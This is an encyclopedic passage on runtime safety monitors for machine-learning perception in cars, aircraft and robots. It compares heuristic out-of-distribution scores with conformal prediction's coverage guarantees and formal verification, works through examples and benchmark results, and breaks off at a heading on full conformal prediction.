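# Formal coverage guarantees and heuristic monitoring in safety-critical machine learning

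## What safety monitors and coverage guarantees are

A safety monitor is a component that checks a machine-learning model in operation and raises an alarm, rejects an output or triggers a fallback when there is reason to distrust the model. Engineers use monitors with models in cars, aircraft, robots and clinics, where a wrong output can injure someone. Many monitors are heuristic, meaning that their designers picked a score and a threshold that worked in tests, but no one has proved a bound on how often they err. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that dates from the late 1990s, provides one kind of bound by replacing the model's single answer with a set of plausible answers. The set contains the true answer with a probability the user fixes in advance, as long as the new data resemble the old in a precise sense. Statisticians call this probability the set's coverage.

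Whether a method with a proof can replace one without is an open question. Two other open questions depend on it: how many vaguer answers and extra alarms the guarantee brings, and where in a safety-critical system each approach belongs.

### Why nobody can check a trained model line by line

Engineers build conventional safety software from a specification. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, they list the hazards, derive safety goals from them, refine the goals into requirements for each piece of software and check the code against those requirements. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed each requirement in the software part of the standard and found that neural networks break this process in two places.

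One break is in the specification. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and there is no good answer, because rules capture such human categories only in part and examples have to supply the rest. A training set cannot replace a specification, because it is a finite and possibly unrepresentative list of cases, while a specification covers every input. The other break is in review. A reviewer can read a braking routine and spot bad logic, but cannot do the same with millions of numerical weights. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) states that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

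Salay and Czarnecki measured how many of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply when software lacks a specification or a readable implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. For software with a specification but an unreadable implementation, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods still apply. For readable software without a specification, about half of each apply. A neural network that processes camera images usually has neither a specification nor a readable implementation.

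That leaves fault tolerance. Engineers accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and try to keep its errors from hurting anyone.

### What happens after the alarm

Monitors are much older than neural networks, and the old ones are simple. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers translate this goal into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle that its laser detects. This doesn't work for a car, because a laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be useless. Raw camera pixels contain the missing information, but no one can write a rule over pixels. So the monitor has to examine the model's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

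There is less agreement on what a monitor should look for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing, separates three targets. A monitor can check for operating conditions the system was never designed for, inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection), or inputs on which this particular model will fail, even if they look ordinary.

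Most research on monitoring stops at raising a flag, as Ferreira and colleagues observe, but a flag protects no one until something acts on it. The system can warn a driver, discard the suspect output, brake, or defer, which means handing the case to a person or a simpler backup. The best-developed version of the backup is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. An uncertified advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A certified decision module monitors the machine's state and switches control to a simple, certified baseline controller when a violation of the safety limits is imminent. The backup need not perform as well as the advanced controller. In the terms of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the design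 separates capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes actions, but its power to carry them out depends on the monitor.

Simplex works poorly for perception because, if only a neural network can find pedestrians in an image, there is no simple backup for it. Ferreira and colleagues report that complex systems therefore tend to return control to a human driver or trigger emergency braking, and both can be dangerous, for example when the driver has only a second to react or the car brakes on a motorway. If the fallback is poor, a car can be unsafe even when its monitor has an excellent detection record.

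### A camera with four labels

A car's camera classifier might label each frame as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or clear road. In this example, a frame is unsafe if acting on the classifier's label would put the car on course to hit someone. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 frames, 100 of them unsafe, a monitor raises an alarm on 92 of the unsafe frames and 45 of the 900 safe ones. Its miss rate, the share of unsafe frames without an alarm, is 8%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of safe frames with an alarm, is 5%.

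Neither rate means much alone. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a miss rate of zero, and *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) acknowledges that a network behind such a monitor is safe but performs badly. The rates also don't show how rare danger is. On a road where one frame in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that misses 8% of unsafe frames and flags 5% of safe ones would raise 92 justified alarms and 4,995 false ones over 100,000 frames.

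A conformal method instead outputs a set of labels, called the prediction set, for each frame from the same camera. Engineers first set aside a calibration set of labelled frames, which they use only to fix a threshold and not for training. The method then gives each candidate label for a new frame a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the label fits the image according to the model, and keeps every label that scores below the threshold. The prediction set might be {clear road} for an empty road at noon and {pedestrian, cyclist} for a blurred figure at dusk. If the user allows an error level, alpha, of 10%, the target coverage is 90%.

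A wide set is appropriate when an image is hard to classify, but a method can always increase coverage by widening its sets. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) points out that at 100% confidence the set contains every possible answer, which makes it useless. For example, a set of all four labels is never wrong but gives the driver no information.

The guarantee requires the calibration frames and the new frame to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together leaves their joint probability unchanged. Informally, the new frame cannot be statistically distinguished from the others. Calibration frames from a dry summer and a new frame from a snowstorm are not exchangeable. Exchangeability is still a weaker assumption than the usual one, that all data are independent draws from one source. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*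 (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with driving data. Snippets from one drive depend on each other, yet each one alone can be exchangeable with a calibration set of snippets from many separate drives. Failures may then come in clusters, which matters little to a driver who will meet at most one such emergency but more to the operator of a fleet.

### Two kinds of claim

The evidence for a heuristic monitor is that its score separated good cases from bad ones in tests. In the common procedure that Luo and colleagues describe, developers train a classifier to recognise unsafe states, plot its detections against its false alarms for every possible threshold, and pick a threshold where the miss rate looks low. That miss rate is accurate for the test data, but whether it will hold for new data after deployment is a matter of judgement.

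The conformal claim has the form "the true answer lies in the set at least 90% of the time, if the data are exchangeable". In symbols, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new frame, Y its true label and C(X) the prediction set. The inequality holds for a finite calibration set and for any model, because a bad model only makes the sets larger. Someone must still judge whether the data are exchangeable.

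The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and possible new frames, not the probability that the set for the frame on the screen contains the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) lists this confusion as a common mistake, and even specialists make it. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient who may have disease A, B, C or D and for whom the method gives the set {B, D} at 95% confidence. They interpret this as a 95% probability that this patient has B or D. The theorem supports only the claim that sets made this way contain the right disease for at least 95% of patients, and for an unusual patient the chance could be far lower. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that such a guarantee may reassure clinicians and regulators, who may overlook its dependence on large calibration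 sets or repeated recalibration.

### Labels and hazards

Coverage guarantees concern labels, while safety claims concern hazards, which ISO 26262 defines as events or states of the system that could lead to a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. Labelling errors vary in how dangerous they are. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp, an example from Ferreira and colleagues, may not change the car's behaviour, but missing a pedestrian who is crossing can be fatal. Even a car that labels every pedestrian correctly can approach one too fast to stop.

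Coverage averaged over labels also doesn't show which labels are missed. If pedestrians appear in 5% of frames, a method whose sets leave out every pedestrian can still reach 95% coverage. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) calls the average guarantee "dangerously misleading" in safety-critical settings because safe decisions elsewhere can offset the risk of a dangerous one in the average.

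Then there is the question of what to do with a set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, note that coverage by itself does not determine an action, and they work out what a cautious decision-maker should assume. For any action, let L_in be the worst loss if the truth lies inside the set and L_out the worst loss if it lies outside. The worst expected loss compatible with the coverage level is

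L_in + α · max(0, L_out − L_in).

In an invented example for the camera, the prediction set is {clear road} and alpha is 0.1. Driving on has a loss of 0 if the road is clear and 1,000 if a pedestrian is there, while braking has a loss of 5 either way. The worst expected loss is then 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for driving on and 5 for braking, so the car should brake even though "clear road" is the only label in the set. At an alpha of 0.001, the worst expected loss from driving on falls to 1, and the car should keep going. A 90% guarantee can therefore be nearly worthless for a decision in which the remaining 10% may include a death. Even this calculation overstates the guarantee, because it assumes that the coverage level holds for the particular image, and standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average.

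Labels therefore still have to be connected to hazards, and there are at least two ways to do this. Luo and colleagues drop the label and define danger by a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car a few moments from now. A situation is unsafe if the true score will fall below a set limit, and the monitor must raise an alarm in at least a share 1 − ε of unsafe situations, where ε is the miss rate the user will tolerate. This guarantee is about hazards, or at least about whatever the score measures. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) skips prediction sets and calibrates the decision. In its simulation, a robot crosses a plaza full of recorded pedestrians and adjusts its caution after each step to keep its average distance from people at two metres or more. Choosing which quantity to bound is a safety decision that no theorem settles. An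 average distance can hide a close pass, and the robot did collide with people when its caution adapted too slowly.

### Formal verification

Formal verification produces a different kind of guarantee about neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines it as a proof that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a chosen region. The proof involves no probability and no calibration set. The most studied property is local robustness. For the camera, this could mean proving that changing any or all of the pixels in a stored image of a pedestrian, each by up to some small amount, cannot change the label. The verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

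Such proofs can require a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, so a verifier that always reaches an answer takes exponential time in the worst case. Faster verifiers compute outer bounds on what the network can output and sometimes return "unknown". *Reluplex* (2017), an early verifier, handled the networks of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a few physical quantities. Progress since then has been steady, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's scoring reflects the field's strictness about soundness, with a tool earning 10 points for a correct answer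 and losing 150 for a wrong one.

Verification also requires a specification, which may be missing. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) stresses that correctness must first be defined in precise mathematical terms. This can be done for the requirement that a label stay the same under small pixel changes, but not for the requirement that a classifier find every pedestrian, because no one can describe in pixels the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A coverage guarantee avoids this problem by using labelled examples in place of a definition, but it is a guarantee about frequencies, so the system can still fail on individual images. A verified property holds for every input in its specified region but guarantees nothing outside it.

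### Where the two traditions come from

Heuristic monitoring descends from fault detection in engineering. Luo and colleagues list its classical tools as duplicate hardware, signal processing, plausibility tests, and mathematical models of the machine whose predictions engineers compare with sensor readings. Each has a known weakness. Duplicate hardware adds components, signal processing works well only in steady operation, plausibility tests miss any fault that looks physically possible, and accurate models are hard to get. These tools usually lacked performance guarantees, and today's monitors inherited their heuristic character.

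Conformal prediction came out of statistical learning theory. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998, reposted in 2013), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik noted that the support vector machine, then a leading classifier, worked very well in practice but gave no usable estimate of how far to trust its answer on one new example. They modified it to return a measure of the evidence for each prediction. The early methods were slow because they retrained the model for every new case. In 2002 the group introduced a version that uses a separate calibration set and needs no retraining, which makes it suitable for large neural networks.

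Some systems now combine the two traditions. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an aircraft's state a short time ahead and converts the prediction into a conformal score. The researchers built it from ten datasets of 50 unsafe runs each and tested it on 500 trajectories, where the measured miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses conformal calibration to avoid tuning its threshold by hand for each task. Its calibration set contains only successful episodes, so it limits false alarms, not misses. The threshold omits the finite-sample correction, so its developers call even the false alarm limit approximate.

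## How heuristic monitors score inputs and where they fail

Most heuristic monitors for neural networks turn something the network already computes into a single score for each input and raise an alarm when that score crosses a threshold. They leave the network unchanged, which avoids the cost and instability of retraining, according to *SABRE* (2026), a study of how to choose among such detectors. Types of monitor differ mainly in which part of the network they use.

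### Scores from the model's outputs

For each label, a classifier's last layer produces a number called a logit, and a larger logit means stronger evidence for that label. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people often read as probabilities. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest of these numbers as a trust score:

s(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

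Here z_k is the logit of label k, and a low score triggers the alarm. The energy score, from 2020, uses the same logits but leaves out the division:

s(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A low value again triggers the alarm, though some papers flip the sign.

Suppose the four-label camera produces logits of 1 for pedestrian, 0 for cyclist, 0 for vehicle and 3 for clear road. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 24.81. The softmax score is 20.09 / 24.81 = 0.81, and the energy score is log 24.81 = 3.21. In a second frame, an object that never appeared in training lies on the road, and every logit is two points lower: −1, −2, −2 and 1. The softmax score is still 0.81, because lowering all logits equally leaves the proportions of their exponentials unchanged, but the energy score drops to 1.21. With thresholds of 0.7 for softmax and 2 for energy, the softmax monitor accepts both frames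 and the energy monitor rejects the second. This example is invented, and an unfamiliar object could just as well raise one of the logits.

### Distances from the training data

The layer before the last one holds the network's features, a long list of numbers that summarises the input. The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. Its developers compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary, separately and together. For an input with features e(x), the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

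d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The monitor raises an alarm when the distance is large. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 6 adds (6/3)² = 4 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 3, and (6/1)² = 36 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

Nearest-neighbour monitors don't assume that each class forms one neat cluster. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to its fifth-nearest stored neighbour. The drawback is that the system must keep and search those features.

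### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, represent the output of a ReLU layer as a string of bits, with 1 for each neuron whose output is above zero and 0 for the rest. After training, they run the training images through the network again and store the bit patterns of the correctly classified ones, separately for each class. In operation, if the network labels an image "vehicle", the monitor compares the image's pattern with those stored for vehicles. The pattern passes if it differs from a stored one in at most γ bits, where γ is a tolerance parameter.

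On handwritten digits, a network with a 1.19% error rate triggered alarms on 7.66% of images at γ = 0, and 10.7% of those alarms were real errors. At γ = 2, alarms fell to 0.6% of images, and 31.66% of them were real errors. Multiplying these figures shows that the monitor caught errors on 0.82% of all images at γ = 0 but only 0.19% at γ = 2, so its miss rate rose from about 31% to about 84%.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

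An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. Its monitor separates two kinds of uncertainty with the entropy H, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If one network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and another gives "clear road" a probability of 1, their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual networks. Each network here has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both networks give 50/50, as they might for an ambiguous image, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because each network's entropy is also 0.69. High disagreement triggers the alarm. The method multiplies the computation by the number of networks, which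 is a burden for a camera that must process many frames a second.

### Choosing the threshold

A common rule sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of known-good data. Engineers might take 1,000 frames that the classifier labelled correctly, sort them by softmax score and put the threshold just above the 50th lowest. The false-alarm rate on those frames is then 5%. The calculation uses no unsafe frames, so the miss rate, the share of unsafe frames that the monitor accepts, could be 5% or 90%. The false-alarm rate can also differ on new data, for example if the weather changes.

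Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises performance over all thresholds. For a monitor, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC implies that a good threshold exists, but engineers may not be able to find it before they encounter the hazard.

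Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether they can. They combined three image datasets, two networks for each and four scores (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and a check on whether features fall inside boxes drawn around the training data), which made 24 monitors. Each monitor had to catch misclassifications under nine threats: three sets of images from unknown classes, three distortions such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, meaning small deliberate changes that cause errors. The researchers set each threshold in four ways, using

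- ordinary data only;
- ordinary data plus samples of the threat to come;
- ordinary data plus the eight other threats;
- all of these together.

With two measures to optimise, that gave 1,728 results. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat the monitor would later face and of no other threat. Dang and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot expect comparable performance without knowing the threat in advance, and they doubt that earlier evaluations, many of which assumed this knowledge, represent real use. Engineers who had examples of a hazard would normally add them to the training set, so the monitor is needed for hazards they have no examples of.

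Tuning on a mix of the eight other threats was no better than tuning on ordinary data, and on one measure it was worse. This is likely because mixing threats spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong predictions, so the best threshold for the mix suits no single threat. Optimising the F1 score, a standard measure that balances catching errors against avoiding false alarms, also caused failures at first, when 116 of 864 runs produced a monitor that rejected every test image. Balancing the data fixed this. The 95% rule did worse than an optimised threshold on both measures that weigh misses against false alarms. The tests used small images and older networks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a car's camera, but the lack of information about new hazards applies there too.

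### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Most of these scores come from research on out-of-distribution detection, where researchers usually judge them by whether they flag unfamiliar inputs, not wrong predictions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference between flagging unfamiliar inputs and flagging wrong predictions, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. It simulated a perfect detector by flagging exactly the test images known to be unfamiliar.

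In most of the tests with unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. Unknown classes should be the easiest case, since any label the network gives to such an image is wrong. Under distortions and adversarial attacks, the detector missed even more of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

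The 7% depends on the mix of ordinary and unknown-class images in the test. A classifier that is 93% accurate on ordinary images makes 700 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test also includes 10,000 images of unknown classes, the classifier gets all of those wrong, and a perfect detector of unknown classes catches 93% of the 10,700 errors. If only 100 images come from unknown classes, which is closer to conditions on most roads, the same detector catches 100 of 800 errors and misses 87.5%.

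The line between familiar and unfamiliar images can also be arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs step by step, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no clear point at which the images became unfamiliar. A detector that rejected the images from the first step would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. The researchers also found that the ranking of six monitors changed when they scored the monitors on detecting the network's errors instead of unfamiliar images. They recommend testing monitors against the errors of the model they will be used with, which takes little extra work because labelled test sets already contain the necessary data.

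### What a classifier never had to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a model trained only to separate known classes often lacks the information to recognise inputs from outside those classes.

The simplest demonstration uses a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy on those classes. The researchers then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Output scores fail in a similar way. A network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

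Li and colleagues built an oracle to see how much of the problem better scores could solve. They trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet networks to separate images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from unfamiliar ones. The oracle was trained on labelled examples of the images it had to detect, an advantage no real monitor has. It still made errors on difficult datasets, and fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC even with the largest model they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the images better using the same features.

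Real monitors did worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular hazard. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the softmax monitor with the 95% rule accepted 66.5% of images on average. Energy and two other output scores also accepted more than 60%. Larger models help. On the hardest dataset, the acceptance rate fell from 77.4% for a standard older network to 56.2% for the largest model.

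The usual fixes also have limits. Training a model to be unsure about a set of outlier images reduced its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the inputs that appear later. Ensembles use disagreement among their members to flag unfamiliar inputs, but the members agree more as training data grows, so this signal weakens even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

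The argument is stronger against the claim that these scores detect unfamiliarity than against their use as error detectors. For example, Li and colleagues count it as a failure that familiar ImageNet photographs showing several objects get suspicious scores. But a safety monitor may be right to flag these photographs, since a classifier that must choose one label can easily choose the wrong one. A monitor that accepts a dog as a truck fails to detect both the unfamiliar input and the error.

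### Results from newer benchmarks

A monitor's test results vary widely with the hazard. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 published monitors. On handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm had the highest AUROC on noisy images, 0.89, but an AUROC of 0 on images with inverted colours, so it rated practically every inverted image as more normal than the originals. Mahalanobis distance scored 1.00 on the inverted images and 0.49 on images with increased contrast.

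Heuristic scores did badly on several harder tests in 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight models trained for ImageNet. With thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, the best combination of detector and model still accepted 64.4% of the misfits. The same detectors do far better on older benchmarks. For example, one detector accepted only 1.2% of photographs of unfamiliar plants when run on one of the eight models. Over half of the misfits are close relatives of the labelled class, such as another breed, and many of those confusions might not make a car unsafe.

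Models that compare images with text did better when given a list of plausible wrong answers written by a language model, but they still accepted at least 51% of the misfits. When the list contained the misfits' true names, the best model accepted only 6%. Its features therefore contained enough information to detect most misfits, provided someone could name them in advance.

Results are similar for inputs other than ordinary photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that worked without labelled failures had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for detecting red ink than black ink on medical photographs of skin, although black looks less like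 the reddish lesions the model had learned to examine. They suspect that colour varies a lot in the training features, in which case the division by variance described above would reduce its effect on the score.

Some reported progress is also an artefact of testing. Some methods combine several scores using weights fitted on unfamiliar images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that their gains disappear when the test images come from a dataset not used in the fitting. It found no such inflation in methods that tune only one constant.

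The test closest to the pedestrian problem comes from Zimmermann and colleagues. Their object detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They then had monitors discard suspicious images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and measured the share of people found in the remaining images. Nearest-neighbour distance raised this share only to 65.1%, and two other unfamiliarity scores reached at most 65.5%. A separate network trained on examples of the detector's failures raised it to 84.5%. Robot developers also train failure detectors, and others build monitors that use a language model's internal activity.

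Training on failures also has a limit, since most of the trained monitor's advantage depended on new images resembling the labelled ones. When the images changed to cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, its average was 34.2%, against 32.8% for nearest-neighbour distance, and it did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on sketches.

### The case for cheap scores

Defenders of heuristic scores can accept most of these numbers and still point to practical advantages. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that the scores work with any model, do not reduce its accuracy and need no examples of unfamiliar data. A softmax score takes a few arithmetic operations on numbers the network has already computed. Looking up an activation pattern takes time proportional to the number of neurons monitored, so it can run on every frame. Azeem and colleagues add that monitoring is a computationally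 light alternative to formal verification, which does not scale to practical networks.

Some results are favourable. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) used a version of the energy score to improve detection on photographs of plant disease while keeping the classifier's accuracy. However, the method requires further training of the model, so it loses one of the advantages just listed.

The most important advantage of heuristic monitors is that they can react to inputs no one anticipated. A distance score can react to an elephant on the motorway even if no one ever collected a picture of one. Cheng and colleagues argue that data from the road will probably differ from any test set, which makes every probabilistic claim about a monitor hard to certify. This objection is fair, and it applies to conformal guarantees too. Their own monitor instead guarantees that any pattern it reports as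 unseen is absent from the stored set. But the prediction may still be correct when the pattern is unseen. On the digits, at γ = 2, about two-thirds of the alarms concerned correct answers.

The plant photographs show that a score can detect inputs very unlike the training data without prior examples of them. But Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results, so an engineer who has to choose in advance should expect worse performance. The evidence supports using these scores as a filter that takes little compute and catches inputs far from the training data, if they are tested on the particular model's errors, but it doesn't justify quoting a miss rate for hazards that nobody has sampled.

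A monitor's score and its alarm threshold are chosen separately, and only the threshold can be corrected statistically. Given labelled examples of unsafe cases, calibrating the threshold can limit the miss rate of any score, even a bad one. But with a score as weak as the one for the dogs, keeping misses to 5% would mean raising an alarm on nearly every safe input as well.

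## How conformal prediction builds sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction provides this statistical correction to the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents the method as a way to make any heuristic measure of uncertainty rigorous. How useful the guarantee is for a deployed system depends on what it averages over.

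### The split method, step by step

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data between training and calibration.

1. Hold out n labelled cases as the calibration set and train the model on the rest.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of the true answer in each calibration case. For a classifier, a common score is one minus the softmax value of the true label.
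3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration frames and an α of 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the four-label camera gives the true labels of its 19 frames these invented scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.55, 0.63, **0.72**, 0.91

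The 18th smallest calibration score is 0.72. Each score is one minus the softmax value, so the method keeps every label with a softmax value of at least 0.28. A blurred figure at dusk gets softmax values of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.36 for cyclist, 0.10 for vehicle and 0.06 for clear road. The scores are 0.52, 0.64, 0.90 and 0.94, so the prediction set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. An empty road at noon, with 0.97 for clear road, gets the set {clear road}. If all four labels had a softmax value of 0.25, every score would be 0.75 and the set would be empty. An empty set always counts as an error because it can't contain the true label, but a monitor could sensibly treat it as an alarm.

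The same steps work for numerical answers. If a model predicts the distance to the car ahead, the score can be the absolute error in metres. A threshold of 1.5 metres then gives an interval that extends 1.5 metres on either side of the prediction.

Step 4 is also equivalent to a hypothesis test on each candidate label. The test counts the calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's, adds one and divides by n + 1. The result is a p-value, and the method keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds α. In the dusk frame, the p-values are 0.25 for pedestrian, 0.15 for cyclist, 0.10 for vehicle and 0.05 for clear road. Each measures how unusual the frame would look among the calibration frames if that label were the true one. They are not the probabilities of the four labels, since they add up to only 0.55.

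This procedure is close to what engineers already do when they set a heuristic monitor's threshold to accept 95% of known-good data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the split method chooses the lowest threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is at most α − (1 − α)/n. Subtracting (1 − α)/n makes it possible to prove the coverage guarantee. With α = 10% and 19 calibration frames, the limit is 5.3%, or one frame.

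### The proof by ranks

Once the true label of a new frame is known, its score can be added to the 19 calibration scores to make a list of 20. If the 20 frames are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank in the list. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest.

The method cannot use this list of 20, because in operation nobody knows the new frame's true score. It has only the 19 calibration scores, but they are enough. If the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it ranks 18th or lower among the 20. If it is higher, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it, and it ranks 19th or 20th. The true label is therefore in the prediction set exactly when the new score ranks 18th or lower. For any n and α such that k is no larger than n,

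P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n + 1)

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability cannot be below the target and cannot exceed it by much:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 19 frames the coverage is exactly 90%, and with 10 frames it is 10/11, or 90.9%. With eight or fewer, k is larger than n, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold and the set must include every label. This becomes a serious obstacle at very small error levels.

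Leaving out the "+ 1" breaks the guarantee. An engineer with ten frames who took the 9th smallest score as the 90% point of the list would get an average coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that without the correction, average coverage can miss its target by up to 1/(n + 1) in either direction. This gap shrinks as n grows and hardly matters at n = 1,000.

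The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores are tied, but the upper bound can fail. For example, a classifier that gave every label of every frame the same score would always produce the full set and so have 100% coverage. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually don't do this.

### What the proof needs and what it ignores

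The proof uses exchangeability once, to show that the new score is equally likely to take any rank. If the calibration data come from a dry summer and the new frame comes from a snowstorm, this no longer holds. The new frame's score will tend to rank near the top, so the set will omit the true label more than 10% of the time.

The same claim explains why the calibration frames must stay out of training. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so their scores, and the threshold computed from them, would be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a subtler version of this mistake as an exercise. An engineer has two trained models, picks the one with the lower error on the calibration set, and then uses the same set to compute the threshold. Neither model trained on those cases, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the choice favoured the model that happened to suit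 those cases. The engineer needs a separate set for comparing models.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so the guarantee holds even for a network that ignores the image. Suppose the camera's classifier gives each label a random score. The true label's score is then random in both the calibration frames and the new frame, so its rank is still uniform and the coverage is still 90%. But every wrong label also has a 90% chance of being included, so the average set contains 3.6 of the four labels, which makes the monitor useless. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal for the size of the sets, although it doesn't affect the lower bound on coverage.

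A team that reports 90% coverage has therefore reported nothing about how good its model is.

### Full conformal prediction

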